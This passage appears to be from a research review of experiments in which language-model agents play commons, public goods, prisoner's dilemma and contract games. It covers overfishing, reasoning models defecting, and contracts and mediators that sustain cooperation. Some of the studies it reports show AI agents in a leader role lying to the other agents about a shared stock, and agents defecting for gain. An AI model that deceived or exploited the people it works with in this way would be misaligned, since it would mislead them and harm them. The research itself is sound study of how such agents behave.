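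Curvo and colleagues also had different models fish the same lake. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then reduced its catch to a sustainable level after hearing from the others, and all of those groups survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived, and with three or four, none did. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent explained that it had taken 20 tons to get ahead. That sounds more like greed than bad arithmetic, although a model's explanation of its own move may not be the real reason for it. The agent agreed to 10 tons as soon as another agent proposed it.

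The result from Curvo and colleagues that fits the diagnosis least well comes from a version of the game about household rubbish. Five housemates must keep removing rubbish, at some loss to themselves, to stop the house becoming unlivable. The researchers describe the mathematics as equivalent to the fishery's. Yet GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B, both Llama-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which failed in the fishery version, kept the house livable for twelve months in every run.

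Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed agents discussing a rota, which never happened in the lake scenario. A more mundane possibility is that some models tend to answer with large numbers, which would empty the lake but keep the house very clean. If any of these explanations is right, a model can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability to think ahead.

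Rehm's 2026 version gives the agents a more immediate reason to fish. Each one needs 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, and drops out for good if it runs short. The eight models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral's Small 4 and Large 3. Among groups that couldn't write their own laws, at least one agent survived all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, but all five survived in only 52.5%. Agents starved in almost half the runs even though the lake could yield 50 units a round and the five agents together needed only 35.

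Rehm then let the lake's capacity shrink from 100 units to 65, so the group had to save in the early rounds for the leaner later ones. Only 2 runs out of 40 kept everyone fed, and 8 lasted to the end. This directly tests planning ahead, and the models did badly. But total supply exactly matched total need, so a group could plan quite well and still starve someone through a single careless harvest. None of the eight models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better.

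### When one agent can take the rest

In all of these experiments, the agents had equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varied the agents' power, using a design that economists had already tried on people. Four copies of a model share a stock worth $120. Each agent may take up to $30 a round, and they cannot talk. After each of twelve rounds, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of $120. With equal roles, five of the six models that Borah reports in most detail (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o3) kept the stock alive for all twelve rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two runs out of five.

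GPT-4o-mini's perfect record is surprising, given that it empties GovSim's lake in a month. The payoffs probably explain part of the difference. In Borah's game, a dollar taken from the stock earns the taker 33 cents, while a dollar left there earns each of the four agents 25 cents in the same round, so an agent gives up only about 8 cents for each dollar it leaves. In GovSim, a fish left in the lake earns nothing that month. Success with equal roles in Borah's game is thus weak evidence that a model would manage a real fishery.

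Borah then gave one of the four agents more power. A boss moves last and sees what the others took, but can still take at most $30. A king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how large the stock is before they choose, and can lie about it.

| Model | Equal roles, runs that lasted | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
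| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Most groups collapsed under a king, often within two rounds. Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, but this had no detectable further effect on how long the stock lasted. Newer models did not always do better. Under a king, every GPT-5 run collapsed, while no run with the older GPT-4o did.

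Groups collapsed sooner when the leader took more of the remaining stock. The correlation between the share taken and survival time was −0.93 across the six models and −0.86 across all eleven that Borah tested. Scores on reasoning quizzes predicted survival much less well. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of its quiz questions, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left and ended the game almost at once. On another quiz, which offered a choice between taking as much as possible now and harvesting sustainably for a higher total, all six models got at least 92% right.

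A strong correlation is close to guaranteed, because whatever the king takes comes out of the stock. It shows who emptied the stock, but not why. The other agents sometimes contributed too. GPT-5's peasants took more than their fair share in 64% of their choices, often reasoning that there was no point in holding back when the king could take everything. Better arithmetic would not solve this problem, because it comes from a lack of trust.

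Selfishness doesn't explain the kings' choices, because a king earns more over the whole game by leaving money in the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. A king who takes it all earns $28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. That king earns $8 for the money taken and $15 for the money left, or $23, and can do the same in every later round, for a total of $276. Borah's results show the same gap. GPT-4o-mini's groups earned $42 across all four agents, while the average agent in GPT-4o's groups earned $238, so even a GPT-4o-mini king who took the whole $42 would have earned much less than the average GPT-4o agent.

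The 2024 diagnosis therefore needs revising. These models can predict how the stock will regrow and recognise that restraint would earn them more. Many of them don't use this foresight when they choose a harvest, and they end up poorer for it. Teaching such a model more about how fish populations grow would be unlikely to help.

GPT-4o does seem to have used its knowledge that the twelfth round was the last. As king, it took about $15 a round until the eleventh, then about $75 in the twelfth, and wrote that it no longer needed to consider sustainability. As a peasant, it reasoned the same way. So at least some of its earlier restraint depended on there being future rounds.

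Borah also tested whether the models were merely acting out the word "king" by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels. GPT-4o still always survived, and GPT-4o-mini still always collapsed.

### Changing what agents are told to think about

Other wording does change the outcome. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules but told agents how favourably they regarded each other, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how readily they followed each other's proposals. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On a measure combining survival and overuse, groups of three scored clearly higher with wholly positive relations than with wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation.

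Describing relations between agents as positive did not always work better than leaving relations out. In groups of five, positive relations hardly affected GPT-4.1, helped Llama-3.3-70B in several arrangements, and both helped and harmed the other two models. Telling groups of three that all their relations were neutral produced worse results than leaving relations out in 11 of 12 comparisons. These descriptions don't change how fast fish breed or how much anyone earns, so a model that sustains the lake under one description but not another has the necessary skill at least some of the time.

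A different change to the prompt suggests a coordination problem. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two sets of reasoning steps, with the same information given to the agents in both. In one set, they told each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that. In the other, they told each agent to work out from the situation whether the group needed to divide the resource, and then to take its own part. Total gain was 207 with the first set and 400 with the second.

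Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that copies of one model make the same prediction about each other and then all adjust in the same direction, so trying to outguess a copy achieves little. If they are right, some groups fail even though every member is willing to share and can do the arithmetic. But their second set of steps also tells agents to divide a resource when one agent's use leaves less for the rest, which gives them part of the answer, as the universalization sentence does.

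### How to tell whether the remaining failures are failures of skill

The simplest missing experiment is to give one agent a lake of its own for twelve months. With no other agents to distrust or outguess, only poor planning could empty the lake early. The quiz question about how much fish a model would take comes close, but it covers a single month and describes four other fishers.

The next step would be to add four simple programs that always catch 10 tons, and to tell the model that they do. A selfish fisher with such partners does best by also catching 10 tons until the last month, so an earlier collapse would still be a mistake. If a model passes both tests but fails with four copies of itself, the problem is either what it expects the others to do or competition with them.

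Experimenters could also ask the agent, just before each harvest, to forecast its total earnings from the catch it plans and from a smaller one. A wrong forecast would be a failure of skill. If the forecast is right and the agent still chooses the catch that earns it less, it has the skill but isn't using it. If it chooses the catch that earns it more at the others' expense, more skill will not help, and the group needs different incentives. Because the question might encourage restraint, experimenters should leave it out of half the runs.

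These tests would need the strongest current models and many more runs than usual. A group with a 55% chance of surviving each run will still survive five runs in a row about 5% of the time.

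## Whether stronger reasoning makes agents less cooperative

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often cooperate less than conventional models when defecting earns more. When cooperating earns more, some reasoning models cooperate fully, but written reasoning leads some other models into repeated retaliation that loses them points. Which company trained a model is generally a better predictor of how cooperative it is than whether it reasons.

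### The experiments behind the claim

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a one-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player contributed all its points or none, and the pot was then doubled. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials with each model.

| Company | Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
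| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Same model, extended thinking on | 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the difference was 98 percentage points for Google's pair and 6 for Anthropic's. Only the Anthropic pair compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The other pairs are separate models, which may also differ in other parts of their training.

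Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason by splitting the decision into steps. With five or six steps, its contributions fell by about 60%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step included "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from a selfish goal in the steps rather than from the extra reasoning.

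GPT-4o and o1 then played ten rounds in mixed groups. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%, as GPT-4o gave less over time and o1 gave somewhat more. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it shared in a pot that GPT-4o had mostly filled. But groups of four o1 agents earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. Choosing a model is therefore a social dilemma too, because a user can earn more than the rest of the group by choosing o1, but everyone earns less if they all choose it.

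In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents could also punish free-riders. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. In the first group, an agent could also spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if no one contributed.

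| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
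| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Every conventional model contributed more than any reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

At high effort, o3-mini also earned less, averaging 37 tokens, which is fewer than if nobody had contributed anything. Its contributions should have raised the average to about 47.5, since each token paid in produces 1.6. Punishment probably destroyed the difference. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three. At high effort, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded, while GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, had the highest earnings. So o3-mini's problem at high effort was more the cost of enforcing contributions than a refusal to contribute. People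 in the experiment that inspired this design punished more often than they rewarded and still contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

### Who trained the model

Reasoning models from different companies behave differently. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents lost nothing by helping others, yet explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3% of o3's private thoughts. It appeared in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

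Affonso makes three comparisons between models with and without reasoning, using cooperation rates from ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more often (36.6%) than its conventional model V3 (31.0%).

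*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a similar result from a prisoner's dilemma in which players receive a signal of how alike they are. Gemini's cooperation was largely the same at four levels of reasoning effort. The main difference was a sharper switch between defecting and cooperating at high effort.

Differences between companies and generations are much larger. Affonso found that cooperation fell across OpenAI's smaller models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rise among Google's newer models suggests that greater capability does not by itself reduce cooperation.

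The larger models don't clearly follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than the two small GPT-5 models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2%. These larger models played only against fixed strategies, once per strategy in each game, so their rates are less precise and not strictly comparable with those of the small models. Still, a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a purchasing agent could go from an agent that cooperates half the time to one that hardly ever does, and tests of general ability would not have predicted the drop.

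Affonso attributes the differences to how each company trains its models after the initial training on text. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because companies also differ in their data, model sizes and much else. None of these experiments compared versions of the same model that had been trained differently.

### What happens in the last round

Two models with similar cooperation rates may cooperate for different reasons. Affonso's players know that the tenth round is the last, so a player who has cooperated only to keep the other side cooperating should defect in that round.

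Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in the ninth round and 57% in the tenth. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but it may just not have applied the logic of the last round. In earlier rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If it kept following this rule in the tenth round, the 57% mostly reflects how many of the fixed opponents had cooperated in the ninth.

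Last-round cooperation is better for an agent's partner than for the agent's own side. Gemini 3 Pro gained extra points by defecting, but a supplier negotiating with such an agent would have good reason to worry about the final order in a contract, and might demand payment in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up those points and was a safer partner. Not all of Anthropic's larger models were as steady, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%.

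### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A steady habit of cooperating can also leave an agent worse off. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for such a habit with a six-player game about a shared danger. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

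An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone gives 20, each player keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40 with probability $1-p$, which is worth $40(1-p)$ on average. The two plans are equally good when

$$40(1-p)=20,$$

that is, when $p=0.5$. Below that, the group does better on average by giving nothing and taking its chances. Above it, the group does better by reaching the target. (No player can reach the target alone, so if the other five give nothing, it is best to give nothing too, even at 90% risk.)

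Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk, whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or 90%. Extreme caution could explain this, since a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing, but it cannot explain why four of the five models also gave when the risk was zero. The table shows the average amount each agent gave when playing with copies of itself. For the last three columns, the prompt used more neutral wording and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

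| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The neutral wording alone changed little, so the stated goal stopped most of the giving at zero risk. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite responded to whether there was a risk, but not to its size.

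Ignorance doesn't seem to be the reason. In separate questions under the original prompt, those two models and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan had the higher average payoff and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. The kings in Borah's shared-resource game had a similar gap between what they could work out and what they did.

This is why a high cooperation rate is weak evidence of skill. At 90% risk, an agent that has weighed the danger and an agent that always pays an equal share both give 20 units, and both look sensible. Their behavior differs only when the danger is small or absent, because the second agent still spends half of its principal's money on protection that is not worth the price. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%, so people did respond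 to the level of risk, though not perfectly.

Other players' behaviour affected the models more than the risk did, but the models often did not respond to it usefully. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted partners. When the partners never gave anything, the group could not reach its target, so every unit the model gave was wasted. Qwen3-235B still gave an average of 12 units after success had become impossible, and Grok 4.20 gave 11. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so poor arithmetic may account for some of this waste.

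### Which agents get copied

People will probably replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more. Whether this favours cooperative agents depends on which other agents people compare them with.

Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent missed it in 19 of 30 games. Suppose such a group falls 2 units short when the risk of losing all remaining units is 90%. Each Gemini agent has 20 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, so it can expect to keep 2 on average, while the Qwen agent has 22 left and can expect to keep 2.2. By skipping the last contribution, the Qwen agent reduced everyone's expected earnings, including its own, by about 18 units, yet it still expects to earn more than any other agent in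 the group.

Huynh and colleagues used the average earnings from their games to calculate what would happen if agents tended to copy others that earned more. In a population of six, all in the same group, copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, the models that spread this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

In a population of thirty that mixes into random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk. Agents could compare themselves with members of other groups, including those who had met the target and kept 20 units each. The result changed once the population reached seven or eight members. At low risk, Qwen3-235B did best in both populations. These results are calculations from one set of games, and the winner can change if copying depends only weakly on earnings or if one of the models is missing. Still, they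 suggest that ranking agents against the others in the same deal could reward those that spoil deals.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, actually ran successive generations of agents, using a donor game with twelve copies of a model. In each round, a donor gives away as much of its resources as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The same two agents never meet again, so a donor can benefit from generosity only through its reputation. Before giving, the donor can see what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

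After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. The prompt tells every agent to finish with as many units as possible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became richer over the generations on average, while GPT-4o's became slightly poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to start by giving away 20% of its resources, and another in the tenth planned to start with 6%. All the agents had the same selfish goal and none was one of the later reasoning models, so neither different goals nor reasoning models can explain why the societies diverged.

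Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success depended on how much its first generation gave away. That generation gave an average of 50% to 54% in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold below which a society ends up in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish one, but early behavior may matter a great deal when new agents learn from old ones.

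When agents could spend resources to destroy some of another agent's, Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in less than 0.1% of encounters and ended up richer, perhaps because the threat alone was enough.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies may have become more generous because of how new agents rewrite the survivors' advice, rather than because of success in the game. Claude may tend to make any advice more generous, and GPT-4o may tend to make it less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different game by adding a comparison in which strategies are passed on without selection for success.

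### When long memories make reasoning worse

The most important question for the pessimists is whether reasoning reduces cooperation even when cooperating would benefit the agents. *The Memory Curse* has the most direct evidence. Its agents had a 99% chance of playing another round with the same partners, for up to 500 rounds, and were prompted to aim for long-term reward.

Seven openly available models played four games in which they could see between zero and eighty past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as agents saw more past rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or higher. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51% with two past rounds to 9.5% with eighty, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

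Agents often cooperated less when they wrote out their reasoning. In the trust game with eighty rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. This was the most extreme result for the model, which almost always cooperated in the other three games even when it reasoned first.

The experimenters then kept the history at eighty rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history, not its length, was the problem. An early defection stays on the record, the agent cites it to justify retaliating, and the other side can then cite that retaliation.

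A different style of reasoning can break this cycle. The experimenters trained Mistral-7B on public goods game examples that reasoned about long-term consequences. With eighty rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. In the trust game, which it wasn't trained on, cooperation rose from 35% to 100%. Because 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, the model may partly have learned to cooperate instead of to think ahead, but the experiment still shows that a model trained to reason can cooperate.

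These results partly support the pessimists, because some agents' reasoning led them to reject cooperation that would have earned them more. But those agents focused too much on the past, which is poor reasoning for a player that wants long-term reward. Most of the models were also conventional ones that wrote out their reasoning when asked, and all were weaker than the best models of late 2026.

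### Why the cooperation rates conflict

The same model can cooperate much more in one study than in another. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that Li and Shirado gave it, but it cooperated in 36.6% of its moves in Affonso's cooperation games, which were mostly repeated. *CoopEval* also found that recent models usually defect in one-shot games, where no later round can reward cooperation.

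Li and Shirado ran ten-round games but did not tell the agents in advance that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. The low contributions from o1 therefore show how it acts when it has no clear reason to expect further interaction. They do not show that it would contribute little in a relationship it expected to last.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested newer models in a harmony game, where cooperating is the best move even for a selfish player. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all running as reasoning models, cooperated every time, while the study's conventional models did not understand the game perfectly. The reasoning models also tended to respond more strongly to their partner's strategy. This suggests that reasoning often makes agents follow incentives more closely, which lowers cooperation when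 defection gives the higher payoff and raises it when cooperation does.

The goal in the prompt explains some of the remaining conflict between findings, but not all of it. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a selfish goal cut Claude Haiku 4.5's giving at zero risk from about 20 units to almost none. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o1-mini free-rode most of the time even though the prompts set no goal. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their own units, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous because a good reputation in that game could be worth more than the units given away.

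A third source of conflict is the size of the payoffs, which can change how models play even when the incentives stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma with all the payoffs multiplied by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this should change nothing, like quoting prices in pence instead of pounds. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, with most of its defections at the smallest payoffs. Qwen3-235B's rate fell slightly as the payoffs grew, from 49% to 40%. Averaging the models hid much of the change, because their cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions.

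The effect of an instruction also depended on the size of the numbers. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. At most scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 21 percentage points more when the prompt called it cooperative, but at the two smallest scales it cooperated 22 points less. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the selfish description at every scale. One possible reason is that the prompt casts the players as suspects under interrogation. A "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police, which in the usual version of the story means betraying the other prisoner. But this would not explain why the effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed when only the numbers changed.

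## Whether contracts, mediators and self-made rules produce cooperation

Selfish agents mostly cooperate when they can sign contracts or hand their moves to a mediator, provided that the experimenters supply software to carry out the terms. When nothing enforces a contract, even strong 2026 models often break it for a small gain. Laws that agents write for themselves seem to help when resources are plentiful but barely help in scarcity.

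### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in *CoopEval*: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In every prompt, they told the agent to maximise its own points. In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of these games.

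Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, the models played two other dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but one who drops to 4 earns 6, so the sellers have reason to keep undercutting each other until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest more money while a business owner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both earn 10 if the investor does so and the owner shares. An owner who keeps everything earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing, so an investor who fears this holds back, and both earn 4.

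Tewolde and colleagues added one cooperation mechanism at a time to each game. The simplest is repetition, in which the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, lasting cooperation then earns each player $2/(1-0.8)=10$ points on average, compared with $3+0.8/(1-0.8)=7$ for defecting from the first round against a partner who then always defects.

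Under the reputation mechanism, agents change partners every round, but each agent sees how its new partner has behaved. One version shows only the partner's own recent games. The other also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved before meeting it, and so on. The extra history helps an agent tell a partner that cheated a cooperative agent from one that was punishing a cheat.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Each agent first designs a mediator by stating which move it should make for each possible number of delegating players. The agents then vote for all the designs they approve of, and the game uses the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. In a prisoner's dilemma between A and B, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If B delegates, A earns 2 points by delegating too and only 1 by defecting alone.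 If B plays for itself, the mediator defects for A, so A does as well by delegating as by defecting. A therefore never does worse by delegating. A mediator that always cooperated would be a bad design, because B could defect against it and take 3 points while A got none.

Agents propose and vote on contracts in the same way, but a contract takes effect only if every player then signs it. It attaches a payment to each move. Suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. The payoffs become:

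| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Whatever B does, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gained A 1 point in the original game, so any payment larger than 1 makes cooperation the better move.

### What theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among selfish players. Their theorem applies to any game with an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation. Adding a contract or a mediator creates a new equilibrium in which players get the payoffs of the better outcome. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation do too, if another round is likely enough.

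The proofs all use the same kind of strategy, in which everyone follows the cooperative plan until someone departs from it, and then everyone returns to the bad equilibrium. With a mediator or a contract, the players propose and approve only the right design, and play the bad equilibrium if another design wins. The threat of retaliation is believable because these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing course at any stage, even after someone else has broken the plan.

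The simpler version of reputation has a weaker guarantee, only a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out. An agent that sees a partner's past defection, but not whom the partner was facing, cannot tell cheating from justified punishment. Agents in the experiments saw only three rounds of history. For records that short, Tewolde and colleagues prove only this weaker guarantee for repetition and for both versions of reputation.

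The theorem also doesn't rule out mutual defection. If each player expects the others to defect and refuse every contract, no player can gain by acting differently. Cooperation is therefore possible in theory under each mechanism, but only experiments can measure how often agents achieve it.

### What the agents achieved

The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows recovered welfare, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column gives the average after replicator dynamics, the calculation in which models that earn more become more common.

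| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
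| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts rank first on average mainly because of the public goods game. Repetition works less well in that game because a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract charges only the free-rider. In the trust game, repetition did slightly better than contracts and needed no payments.

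Early defection seems to be one reason reputation did worst. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut its partner at least half the time, so agents soon met partners with bad records. They then defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time. Strangely, they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Reputation did make Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents generous in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, but they played only with copies of the same model.

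Most groups produced a workable contract or mediator. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection no matter what the other players did. One good proposal is often enough, because the whole group can vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was sound, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators in the mixed population.

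A group can do well under a contract that leaves one member's principal worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 units on average, less than the 1 unit it would have kept if nobody had cooperated, while another model earned 1.78. Claude's earnings varied so much between repetitions that a few lopsided contracts may explain its low average.

### Why selection helped, and on what condition

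Replicator dynamics made the unmodified games worse, because the models that cooperated most earned least and died out. Each mechanism for which Tewolde and colleagues could do the calculation reversed this. Under a good contract, an agent that keeps defecting pays for it every time, so the weaker models lost ground and recovered welfare rose to almost 1. (The calculation needs fixed match-ups, which a game with changing partners doesn't have, so there is no figure for reputation.)

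This is encouraging if people replace agents that perform badly, as optimists expect. It also partly addresses a concern from Huynh and colleagues' game, where copying the best earner in a group could spread an agent that spoiled deals. If the rules make spoiling a deal unprofitable, selection favours agents that keep deals.

The results for contracts and mediators depend on perfect enforcement. The game's software transfers points as soon as a player defects and makes the mediator's moves exactly as promised, so no player can refuse to hand over points, dispute what happened or bribe the mediator. Repetition needs no enforcer, and the score with it still rose from 0.59 to 0.99. But players must meet again, recognise each other and see an accurate record of past moves.

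### Letting the agents make the laws

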